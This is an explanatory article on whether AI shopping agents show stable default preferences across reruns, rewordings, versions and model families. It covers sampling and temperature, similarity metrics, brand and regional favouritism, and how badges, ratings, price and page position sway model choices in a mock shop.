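# Do AI Agents Have Stable Default Preferences? Differences Across Models, Versions and Repeated Runs

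## What is a default preference, and what could make it stable?

An AI shopping agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, to find and buy things for a person. It reads a shop's pages and adds a product to the basket. Many of the requests it receives are short. For example, a user might write "buy me a good stapler", and the agent picks one of the shop's eight staplers, all of which work well.

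That pick involves several decisions the user never made. The agent has to decide how much is too much for a stapler, whether a tenth of a star in the average rating outweighs two dollars, whether a known brand is worth anything in itself, and whether this person staples three sheets at a time or thirty. The user may have views on some of this, but the request doesn't include them, and the agent still has to choose a specific stapler. An agent's *default preference* is the pattern of choices it makes when the instruction leaves the choice open. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, not to whether the model wants anything.

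In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this situation as a mock online shop. They showed an agent eight listings of one kind of product, such as staplers, and told it that the buyer had no particular requirements and that it should judge what would suit "a typical person". They treated its choices as the model's baseline. Even that prompt is a hint, though, and an agent without it might choose differently.

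### How much a short request leaves out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". It focuses on software developers, such as one who builds a travel assistant without specifying whether it should remind people about visas. The idea applies to shopping with little change, where an *underspecified instruction* is a request that several options satisfy equally well.

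Better requests cannot fully solve the problem, because users cannot specify what they want in every case. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the difficulty to writing contracts. A shopper cannot rank every possible purchase in advance, just as two firms cannot write down what should happen in every circumstance. Designers therefore have to decide how an agent should fill the gaps and when it should return the decision to the user.

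An agent usually hands a decision back to the user by asking a question. According to *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for how agents work with users, most agent benchmarks assume that the user has stated every relevant preference at the start. Some newer ones require the agent to draw out preferences in conversation. Direct questions can't reveal every preference, because people form some only after they see what is available. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for safe delegation: the user can state the preferences beforehand, a machine can check the outcome, and little is at stake. Reordering the usual printer paper meets all three conditions, while planning a honeymoon meets none of them.

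"A good stapler" is hard to place on that scale. The stakes are tiny and anyone can check that it staples, but the user has said almost nothing about what they want. People would also most like to hand over this sort of errand without discussion, and an agent that asked six questions about staplers would defeat the purpose. So agents probably fill in missing preferences without asking most often for cheap, routine goods, where each choice matters least and people make the most purchases.

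A single sentence about the user can tell an agent some of what that user wants. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) adds user profiles such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products." Without a profile, the agent is free to decide for itself what counts as the best option, and the preferences it shows then are its default preferences.

### What comes from the model and what comes from the page

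The choice depends on what Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) call "model priors and environmental cues" in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*.

The priors come from training. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a large collection of text, a stage that Anthropic's *Glossary* calls pretraining. Further training, known as *post-training*, then turns the model into an assistant. At some point in this training, the model learns associations about brands, prices and what makes a stapler "good". The cues are whatever the shop puts on the screen, such as the order of the listings, the prices and star ratings, a "best seller" badge or a discount in red.

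To tell the two apart, an experimenter changes one and keeps the other fixed. Allouah and colleagues, for instance, shuffle the eight products between trials. If the agent keeps buying the same stapler wherever it appears, something about that stapler is driving the choice. If the agent keeps buying whatever is in the top left corner, it shows a *position effect*, a change in how often a product is chosen caused only by its position.

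An experiment can show what changed an agent's choice, but it cannot divide every choice into a part due to the model and a part due to the page. A badge on the page affects the choice only if the model gives weight to badges, so its effect depends partly on the model. A brand name also appears on the page, but its associations come from the model's training.

An agent can also switch products without changing its values. Gebreegziabher and colleagues distinguish values, which are fairly stable principles such as frugality, from preferences, which are trade-offs that depend on the available options. If a frugal agent buys a blue stapler on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, after the price of the blue one has risen by three dollars, it is still acting on the same principle. Comparing default preferences therefore requires showing every agent the same products at the same prices.

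### Why one prompt can give several answers

Even with the same model, the same wording and the same eight staplers, the agent may buy a different stapler the second time because of how language models generate text.

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it does the following:

1. It reads all the text so far, including the user's request and whatever it has already written.
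2. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
3. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process starts again.

The drawing step is *sampling*. How strongly it favours the leading candidates depends on a setting, the *temperature*, written T below. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

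pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Say the agent has written "I will buy the" and only two continuations are plausible, stapler A with a score of 2.0 and stapler B with 1.6. At temperature 1 the formula gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. At 0.5 the split is 69 to 31, and at 0.2 it is 88 to 12. Raising the temperature to 2 brings the two closer together, at 55 to 45. The scores never moved. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software is supposed to skip the draw and take the likeliest token.

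Real agents rarely decide in a single word. Allouah and colleagues instruct theirs to explain its reasoning before it buys, and the model samples each word of that explanation at random from a probability distribution. If it samples "durable" early on instead of "affordable", that word becomes part of the input for every later word, and the agent may choose a different stapler. The overall probability of choosing A is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end with A. In practice nobody can calculate that sum, so researchers estimate it by running the agent many times and counting how often it chooses A.

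A model can word its answers differently and still make the same choice, though. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows three answers from one model that was asked for an unusual cat name, all at temperature 0.2. The phrasing varies a little, but every answer is some form of "Sir Whiskerflame".

Runs can still vary at temperature 0, although in theory they should not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers group users' requests and process them together. The size of the group depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a different result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Differences inside a model are usually far smaller than this,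 but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text.

Users of many current models cannot try this. Pozo Ramos notes in *temperature* that Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. A forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, quotes a similar error message from OpenAI's API.

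Some developers offer a *seed* instead, a number that fixes the random draws. Cohere's *predictable outputs* explains that the same seed gives the same text in consecutive requests, and warns that updates to the model may break this. A seed is useful for finding bugs, but getting the same choice again with the same seed is almost no evidence of a preference. The run repeats the same random draws, and with another seed the agent might have bought a different stapler.

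### Runs, versions and families

A *run* is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start. *Rerun stability* is how similar a model's answers are across runs with an identical prompt.

A *model family* is the line of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and a *version* is one released model within it. At Anthropic, for example, each model ID refers to one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that these weights stay the same for the life of the ID. It also warns that changes to the systems around the model, including the sampling software, occasionally alter behaviour slightly.

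A new version of a model can change the default settings as well as the weights. Developers can set how much effort the model puts into thinking before it answers. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the default is now medium, whereas it was high for Opus 5. If a test compared the two models' choices of stapler without fixing this setting, any difference could come from the effort level or the weights.

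The user may not choose the switch. For some older Claude models, Anthropic offered short names that pointed to the latest release of a model. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, these names typically moved to a new release within a week. Developers can avoid this by requesting a specific version, at least until Anthropic retires it. Someone using a shopping app has less control, because the company behind the app picks the model and doesn't have to announce a change.

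This gives three comparisons:

- **Between runs:** the version, prompt and page all stay the same, and any differences come from sampling and from the servers.
- **Between versions:** an older and a newer model from one family face the same staplers.
- **Between families:** models from different developers do.

The second and third depend on the first. Suppose each version runs once, and the old one buys A while the new one buys B. If the old version would buy B in 40% of runs, we would learn almost nothing about the update from that result.

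### Two meanings of "stable"

A product's *choice share* is the fraction of runs in which the agent chooses it. Suppose two hypothetical agents are each run many times in January and again in June, with the same two staplers on the same page.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% |
| Agent 2 | A 100% | B 100% |

Agent 1 is variable but steady. Its choice for any one user is unpredictable, but it picks stapler A for about 600 of every 1,000 users in both January and June. Agent 2 always picks the same stapler in January, which makes it repeatable, but it is unstable because by June it never picks that stapler.

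People call both properties "stability", and a careless tester can confuse them. Someone who tested only in January would call Agent 2 perfectly stable. Someone who mixed equal numbers of runs from both months would find it split 50–50 and might conclude that it chooses at random, even more randomly than Agent 1, although it made the same choice every time within each month. To see what each agent is doing, a tester has to repeat runs on more than one date and analyze each date separately.

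The number of runs also matters. If an agent's true rate of choosing an option is 60%, the standard error with 50 runs is about 7 percentage points, so a result of 60% in January and 54% in June would be no reason to think anything had changed. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points.

The *modal choice* is the option chosen most often. It is easy to report, but it can hide large changes in an option's share and flip after small ones. In a choice between two products, it stays the same if A's share drops from 90% to 55%, but changes if A's share drops from 51% to 49%.

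*Concentration*, the degree to which choices fall on a few products, depends on every product's share. A common measure adds up the squares of the shares. Agent 1 scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. An agent that spread its purchases evenly over eight staplers would score 0.125, and one that always bought the same stapler would score 1. The score is also the probability that two separate runs pick the same product, so two runs of Agent 1 disagree 48% of the time even if the agent hasn't changed. However, the measure ignores which product is chosen most often, so Agent 2's score of 1 in both January and June doesn't show whether it chose the same product in both months.

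Researchers can compare the shortlists that agents suggest using *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If one run names staplers A, B, C, D and E, and another names A, B, C, F and G, the lists share three of seven distinct items, so the score is 3/7, or about 0.43. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for lists with the same items. Order doesn't affect the score, so two lists of the same five staplers score 1 even if one puts A first and the other puts it last.

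Whether 0.43 is high depends on how many products the agent could have named. Two random lists of five from the same eight staplers share about three items on average, so 0.43 is roughly what chance would produce from that set. With a hundred staplers to choose from, two random lists of five would usually share none.

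## Does one model repeat its choice when asked again or in other words?

When a model gets the same shopping question twice, it usually names the same one or two leading brands but changes part of the rest of its list. Rewording the question changes the list more than repeating it does. Almost all of this evidence comes from chat assistants that recommend products, not from agents that buy them, so it is more direct evidence of which products a model would consider than of which one it would buy.

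### The same question again

In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) put 50 buying questions to two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their standard example is "best CRM", a CRM being the software a sales team uses to keep track of its customers. Both models could search the web, and each ran at low and high reasoning effort. The researchers asked each of these four combinations every question 30 times within a single day, for a total of 6,000 runs.

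Two other models then listed the brands each answer recommended, and a brand counted only if both models listed it. Across all pairs of answers to the same question from the same combination, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.50 to 0.54 for the OpenAI model and 0.59 to 0.61 for Claude. If every list had five brands, similarity in this range would mean that two answers shared between three and four brands on average.

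The measuring method may account for some of the difference. The two models that read the answers often disagreed about which brands an answer recommended, and their lists overlapped by only about 0.66. If one of them misses a brand in one run and catches it in the next, an unchanged recommendation looks like a change.

However, a second team, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), got nearly the same figure with better-checked data in *Ask Again*. They sent 200 questions, only 40 of them about products, to the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from Germany and 50 times each from the United States. Two people checked the extracted lists for 180 runs against the original answers and found errors in about 1% of them. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.60, ranging from 0.57 to 0.63 across the three services.

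They also recorded which item came first, which is the closest thing in a chat answer to a purchase. Two answers to the same question put a different item first 32% of the time. The first item still varied less than the whole list, and all 50 runs gave the same first item about five times as often as they gave the same list.

Stability depended mainly on the individual question. Differences between questions explained about two thirds of the variation in how well answers agreed, while topic, service and country together explained less than 5%. A tester could therefore predict little about stability from a request's topic.

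SparkToro, an audience research company, used a much stricter test and found far less repetition. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search nearly 3,000 times in total. Two answers had less than a 1 in 100 chance of naming exactly the same brands, and closer to a 1 in 1,000 chance of also listing them in the same order. But some answers named two or three brands and others more than ten, and a single extra name was enough to make two lists count as different. The volunteers' locations and chat histories may also have added to the variation.

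### The same request in other words

People who want the same thing rarely type the same words. In a second experiment, Jack and colleagues wrote around five variants of each of about 20 buying questions and ran every variant 20 times on three of their four combinations, adding roughly 6,000 runs. Some variants were cosmetic, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM". Others added a constraint, such as a country or "for SaaS startup under 50 people" (SaaS is software rented over the internet).

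| Two answers compared | Average Jaccard | Brands in common, if both lists had five |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model | 0.50–0.61 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Same prompt, other company's model | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 | 2.2 |
| Added constraint | 0.135 | 1.2 |

The last row is weak evidence of instability, because a small startup and a large company may need different software. A model that recommended the same products to both could be failing to use relevant information. The row for cosmetic rewording matters more for default preferences, because the buyer wants the same thing in every version.

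By these figures, changing a few words altered the list about as much as switching from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jack and colleagues describe rewording as worse than switching company, but their data can't establish this. The 95% confidence interval for cosmetic rewording runs from 0.215 to 0.361, which includes the 0.33 for switching company. The two figures also come from different sets of questions, the 50 in the first experiment for switching company and the 20 or so in the second for rewording. If the second set happened to cover more crowded markets, its lists would overlap less regardless of wording.

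Another problem is that list length affects the similarity score. The paper counts "what are the best CRMs" and "recommend a CRM" as cosmetic variants, but the first asks for several products and the second for one. If a model answers the first with five brands and the second with its top choice among those five, the Jaccard similarity is only 0.2, even though the two answers agree about which product is best.

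Employees of Unusual, a firm that advises brands, wrote the paper. It argues that tools which track a brand through a fixed set of prompts mostly measure the choice of prompt. That conclusion suits the firm because it sells other advice, but at least the rerun figures match those in *Ask Again*, which is by academics.

More reasoning did not make the answers more repeatable. Going from low to high effort moved the rerun figure from 0.50 to 0.54 for the OpenAI model and from 0.61 to 0.59 for Claude. For reworded prompts, the difference for the OpenAI model was at most 0.05 in either direction, and Claude was not tested on them at high effort. The paper suggests that extra reasoning helps a model settle on an answer in mathematics because there is one correct answer, whereas "best CRM" has many defensible answers.

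SparkToro's results, which co-founder Rand Fishkin described in the company's *Office Hours* (2026), seem to show the opposite. SparkToro asked volunteers how they would prompt an AI for headphones as a gift for a relative who travels, and got 142 prompts, hardly any of them alike. Its partner Gumshoe, which sells AI tracking, ran all 142 through seven families of models. Fishkin said that brands appeared about as often as they would if one prompt had been run a hundred times, with Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser usually near the top.

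The two results conflict less than they seem to. The headphone test had 994 runs, which is 142 times seven, so each model family apparently answered each prompt once. That is enough to show that brand frequencies hold up when many wordings are pooled, but not whether one particular wording favours Bose and another Sony, because those effects would cancel out in the total. The markets also differ in size. Fishkin estimated that only 20 to 25 headphone options ever came up. When SparkToro repeated the exercise with brand design agencies, of which there are tens of thousands, even the leading names appeared far less often.

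### Favourites that persist

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) looked for what stays the same when the question changes. Their method, ChoiceEval, begins with nine kinds of consumer, such as those on a budget or those who care most about the environment. For each kind, GPT-4o wrote 23 questions on each of ten topics, for a total of 207 questions per topic. In March 2025 they put every question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in a fresh chat and extracted up to five recommendations from each answer.

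A model's favourite on a topic is the name that turns up in the largest number of these top fives. Averaged over the ten topics, the favourite appeared in 70.3% of DeepSeek's answers, 71.2% of Gemini's and 75.9% of GPT's. The averages hide large differences between topics:

| Topic | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | Samsung, 91.0% | Samsung, 97.1% | Samsung, 100% |
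| Electric cars | Tesla, 90.7% | Tesla, 92.2% | Tesla, 88.9% |
| Laptops | Lenovo, 69.9% | Dell, 85.3% | Dell, 82.1% |
| Running shoes | Brooks, 69.8% | Nike, 85.9% | Nike, 72.5% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 64.4% | Marriott, 77.2% | Marriott, 42.5% |
| Weekend getaway cities | Asheville, 30.6% | Portland, 28.0% | Paris, 51.2% |

On the six commercial topics alone, the averages rise to about 79% for Gemini and DeepSeek and 88% for GPT. Topics with many possible answers, such as cities for a weekend away, lower the overall averages. All three models were several generations old by late 2026, so the table is poor evidence of what current models favour.

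Rienecker and colleagues also repeated the exercise five times and ranked the brands by how often each one appeared. For laptops, the correlation between any two rankings was at least 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of ten brands lowers the correlation to 0.988, so the order changed little. But each ranking adds up the answers to 207 questions, and such totals can stay the same while the individual answers change, as with the agent that picked stapler A in 60% of runs in both January and June.

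The models favoured some regions as well as some brands. The study assigned each recommended company, university or city to the United States, Europe or Asia and compared how often each region appeared. GPT recommended American running shoe brands about 4.4 times as often as European ones and 7.2 times as often as Asian ones. For electric cars, the ratio of American to European brands was 2.4 for Gemini, 3.1 for GPT and 2.0 for DeepSeek. For smartphones, however, Gemini and DeepSeek recommended American and Asian brands about equally often, and GPT recommended Asian brands somewhat more often.

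DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, leaned less towards America on average. It recommended European cities for a weekend away about 2.7 times as often as American ones. But on other topics it leaned towards America at least as far as the American models did. Its preferences for American over European universities and for American over Asian running shoes were the strongest of the three models.

It is harder to say whether these ratios are unfair. The authors note that the ten largest running shoe brands by sales include four American, three European and three Asian companies, and that the Chinese firm BYD sells more electric cars than anyone else. But counting companies ignores how much each sells. If Nike outsells most of its rivals put together, a model that often names Nike may be reflecting the market. The authors also asked every question in English, which may have favoured brands well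 known to English speakers.

### How a favourite can survive while the list changes

ChoiceEval tracks one brand across many answers, while Jaccard similarity compares whole lists. Suppose a model always includes Sony when it recommends five pairs of headphones and picks the other four at random from 12 other brands. Sony appears in 100% of the answers, but two of the model's lists have an average Jaccard similarity of only about 0.32, close to the figure for cosmetic rewordings.

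Real lists seem to follow this pattern. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, a companion study by Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), put a description of the buyer before each question, such as the owner of a small business in London or a purchasing executive at a large American company. The study sorted brands by prominence and compared the recommendations for different buyers. Among category leaders such as Salesforce, 20 to 29% of the combined set changed from one buyer to another, compared with 39 to 75% among mid-sized brands.

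Some of that turnover would have happened even if the same buyer had asked again, and the samples at each level were too small to give margins of error. With the OpenAI model, the brands just below the leaders changed even less than the leaders did, but the gap between leaders and mid-sized brands appeared on both companies' models.

The SparkToro data fit this too. On average, the three brands that a tool mentioned most for a given prompt appeared in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's. ChoiceEval found roughly the same range with different models and questions.

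When volunteers asked ChatGPT where to go for cancer care, City of Hope appeared in 69 of 71 answers but came first in only about a third of them. An agent that buys one product has to choose a single brand, so a brand could be on nearly every shortlist and still lose most of the purchases. A model may also name a brand without recommending it.

### Where the differences between identical runs come from

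At least three things can differ between two runs of an identical prompt: the random draws during sampling, the arithmetic on the server, and the web pages the model finds.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that sampling has larger effects in an agent than in a plain chatbot. An agent writes its own search queries, so one different word can bring up different pages. If it searches for "best heavy duty stapler" in one run and "best desk stapler" in the next, it chooses from different products each time. A fixed seed repeats the random draws, but web pages and databases can still change between runs.

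The arithmetic varies with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. According to *LLM-42* (2026), this happens because graphics chips split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. BF16, a compact number format that many models use, rounds 1.00012 to 1. More precise formats reduce the problem, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that they don't guarantee identical results, because they can't represent every number exactly either.

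If an agent is asked for "a good stapler" and the page lists eight adequate ones, some will probably be nearly tied, and rounding errors can change which one it picks. Rounding may therefore matter more for underspecified instructions than for questions with a clear answer.

Operators can remove this source of variation. Willison (2025) describes code from Thinking Machines that makes the result independent of the batch, and reports that it made the open model Qwen3-8B give identical output every time.

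Answers from AI search services change a good deal even within a day. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put Swiss consumer questions to four such services up to ten times in a row. Among answers less than 24 hours apart, the cited websites had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the topic, and the brands mentioned had a similarity of 0.33 to 0.48. Over a separate period of about six weeks, the similarity of cited websites from one day to the next was 0.34 to 0.42, almost the same range. This suggests that changes to the web were not the main cause, since they should have made answers from different days differ more than answers from the same day.

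Differences in the web pages used explain only part of the difference in recommendations. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues scored the similarity of pairs of ChatGPT answers, giving more weight to the top of the list, with 1 meaning the same items in the same order. Pairs averaged 0.73 overall, while those that had used the same search query and cited the same websites scored 0.82. In data from Jack and colleagues, Claude consulted a steadier set of websites at high effort, with overlap rising from 0.63 to 0.74, but its recommendations became no steadier.

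The remaining possible causes are sampling, arithmetic and things the companies do out of sight, such as sending some users to an experimental version. Outsiders can't separate these in a finished product. A developer with direct access to a model can, for example, remove the sampling by setting the temperature to 0 where the provider allows it, but the other two causes remain.

### How many runs a claim needs

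Since single answers vary this much, a claim about a default preference needs repeated runs. Suppose a brand appears in a share *p* of *n* independent runs. The 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

and it is widest when p is 50%. The table uses a slightly more accurate version, the Wilson interval, which matters mainly when there are few runs.

| Runs | Margin of error near a 50% share |
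|---|---|
| 8 | ±28 points |
| 30 | ±17 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 385 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Jack and colleagues ran each question 30 times. If a brand appears in half of those runs, its true share could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Their averages are more precise because they combine many questions. Shares near 0 or 100% take fewer runs to estimate with the same precision. At 90%, about 140 runs are enough for a margin of error of 5 points.

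Comparing two models, or two versions of one model, takes more runs because both shares are uncertain. When both shares are near 50%, a margin of error of 5 points on the difference requires about 770 runs of each. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change of 5 points needs about 1,570 runs of each.

How hard it is to identify the product a model picks most often depends on the size of that product's lead. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested this by drawing small samples from their 50 runs. In seven cases out of ten, the top product led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, and eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. Where the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified the top product about half the time, and 25 runs only about 60% of the time. For example, if a model picks stapler A in 55% of runs and stapler B in 45%, A will lead after eight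 runs only 48% of the time. The two will tie 26% of the time, and B will lead the other 26%.

Repeating one prompt also doesn't reduce the error that comes from its wording. Suppose a brand's share averages 50% across all the ways buyers might phrase a request, with a standard deviation of 20 points between phrasings. A tester who runs one phrasing 400 times will measure the share for that phrasing accurately, but the result will typically be about 20 points from the average. If the tester spreads the 400 runs over 20 randomly chosen phrasings, the typical error falls to about 5 points.

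Commercial advice can overlook the error that comes from the choice of prompts. In SparkToro's webinar, Fishkin passed on a recommendation from Gumshoe to run ten prompts, each phrased seven ways, on seven models. This produces 490 answers and supposedly gives a margin of error of 5 points, which twenty rounds would reduce to 1 point. Those margins are about what the simple formula gives for 490 and 9,800 independent runs. But all twenty rounds use the same ten prompts, so if those prompts are a poor sample of what buyers ask, more rounds won't reduce the resulting error.

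## Do different models choose different products from the same list?

Models from different developers often favour different products, even when shown the same listings at the same prices. Most of the evidence comes from ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), a mock shop built by Allouah and colleagues. Two chat assistants may recommend different brands only because they found different web pages. ACES rules this out by having every model choose from the same fixed stock.

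### How the mock shop works

The researchers stocked the shop with eight Amazon listings for each of eight kinds of product: fitness watches, iPhone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines. Each page shows all eight listings of one kind in two rows of four, with details such as the title, price, star rating and number of reviews. In each trial, the software sends the model a screenshot of the shuffled page along with the open-ended prompt. The model states its criteria, how well each product meets them and what it has assumed about the buyer, then names one product to buy.

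The experiment leaves out much of real shopping. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that the agent doesn't read reviews, scroll through further pages or go back and forth between products, and that it says what it would buy instead of clicking on it.

Whether an agent looks further into product details can considerably affect its choice. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in another simulated shop, where they could impose an artificial penalty for inspecting those details. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* that agents that faced this penalty and had only a vague instruction were less likely to pick the lowest unit price. In ACES, an agent never has to decide whether to look further, so the ACES results apply only to the choice between products already in view.

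Allouah and colleagues focus on three models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prompt specified a budget, a colour or a brand, all three almost always bought a product that met the requirement. The models therefore differ in how they choose when the user hasn't specified a requirement.

### Which products win

Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, in 45% of runs, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it in about 25%. Shuffling the list rules out position as the cause, so the gap reflects how the models respond to the watches themselves.

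Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In a related experiment, the team measured baseline shares with 200 runs per model and product category. With that many runs, the 20-point difference between 45% and 25% would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

Choices were also concentrated. If one of eight watches takes 45% of purchases, the sum of squared shares is at least 0.246, about the same as if the agent split its purchases evenly among only four of them. Some stapler brands, including Amazon Basics and Arrow, got no purchases. A brand with no purchases in 200 runs could still have a true share of up to about 1.5%, which could mean many sales in a large market.

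### How to measure what drives a choice

We can't tell from the 45% figure whether Claude chooses the Fitbit because of its brand, price or rating. To find out, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the page for each product category, or 4,000 per model, changing several things at once.

According to their slides, the researchers multiplied each price by a random factor, between 0.74 and 1.35 about two thirds of the time. A product with 4.5 stars could end up anywhere from 4.1 to 4.9, and review counts varied even more widely. Between one and four products received a "Sponsored" tag. Of the rest, one received an "Overall Pick" badge, the shop's own endorsement, and another received a warning such as "Only 3 Remaining". Assigning the badge at random separates its effect from that of product quality, which is hard to do in a real shop because better products tend to earn the endorsements.

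The team then fitted a *conditional logit model*, a standard tool in economics for choices from a list. It gives each product *j* on page *i* a score:

Vᵢⱼ = position + badges + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ (rating) + β₃ ln(reviews) + θⱼ

The βs and the position and badge terms are weights that the researchers estimate from the agent's choices. The last term, θⱼ, is a constant for each product that captures the effect of everything the experiment doesn't vary, such as the brand, the title and the picture. Two models could therefore weigh price and ratings identically and still buy different staplers because their constants differ.

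The scores become probabilities through the formula

Pᵢⱼ = exp(Vᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vᵢₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. This has the same form as the formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities at temperature 1. It follows from assuming that the agent adds a random amount to each score, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and takes the product with the highest total.

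For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated weight of the Overall Pick badge is 1.060. Suppose a product without the badge has a 10% chance of being the agent's choice, and its seven rivals share the other 90%. Adding the badge multiplies the product's term in the formula by exp(1.060), or about 2.89, and leaves the rivals' terms alone. The new probability is

(0.10 × 2.89) / (0.10 × 2.89 + 0.90) = 0.289 / 1.189 ≈ 24.3%

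The same badge adds a different number of percentage points depending on how often a product is already chosen. It would raise a product chosen 1% of the time to only 2.8%, and one chosen 50% of the time to 74%. Comparisons between models therefore need a common starting point.

### How the models weigh price, ratings and badges

Every product in the table starts at 10%, and only one thing changes at a time. The figures in the rows for reviews, price and low stock come from applying the formula to the weights that Allouah and colleagues published.

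| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating up by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price cut by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Only X Remaining" tag | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Each change shifts all three models' choices in the same direction, although the effect of the low-stock tag is statistically significant only for Gemini. The effects differ considerably in size. The shop's endorsement influences Gemini far more than the other models, while for GPT-4.1 an extra tenth of a star has a slightly larger effect than the endorsement. For every model, an extra tenth of a star raises a product's chance of being chosen more than a 10% discount does.

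The weights in a logit model are relative to the randomness in the choices. If two agents make the same trade-offs but one follows them more consistently from run to run, all of its weights will be larger. Larger numbers in one column therefore don't necessarily mean that a model has a stronger preference for a feature. Dividing one weight by another cancels out this difference, and dividing by the price weight, β₁, expresses the result in terms of price. A seller whose product gains an advantage with weight β could multiply its price by exp(β / |β₁|) and keep the same share.

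| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating up by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

The differences between models remain after this correction. GPT-4.1 and Claude have almost the same price weight, but GPT-4.1 accepts about twice as large a price increase for a better rating. However, the largest figures are extrapolations. The random price factor was 2 or more in only about one in a hundred draws, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about products that cost twice as much as usual.

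### Which spot on the page each model favours

The position weights also show how often each model would choose each spot if all eight products were the same. If position had no effect, each model would choose every spot 12.5% of the time.

| Spot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
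| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favour the top row, though Gemini's preference is much weaker. GPT-4.1 favours the left-hand column and chooses almost equally among the other three. Claude favours the two middle columns, and Gemini leans to the right. A shop that uses the top left corner for the product it most wants to sell would do very well with GPT-4.1 and slightly worse than average with Claude.

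The Sponsored tag lowers a product's chances in a given spot, but sellers usually pay for a sponsored listing to get a better spot. If an advertisement moved a product with a 10% share from the bottom row straight up to the top row and added the tag, the published weights imply that its share would rise to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1. It would rise to only about 11% with Gemini, because the two effects almost cancel.

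### When only one thing differs

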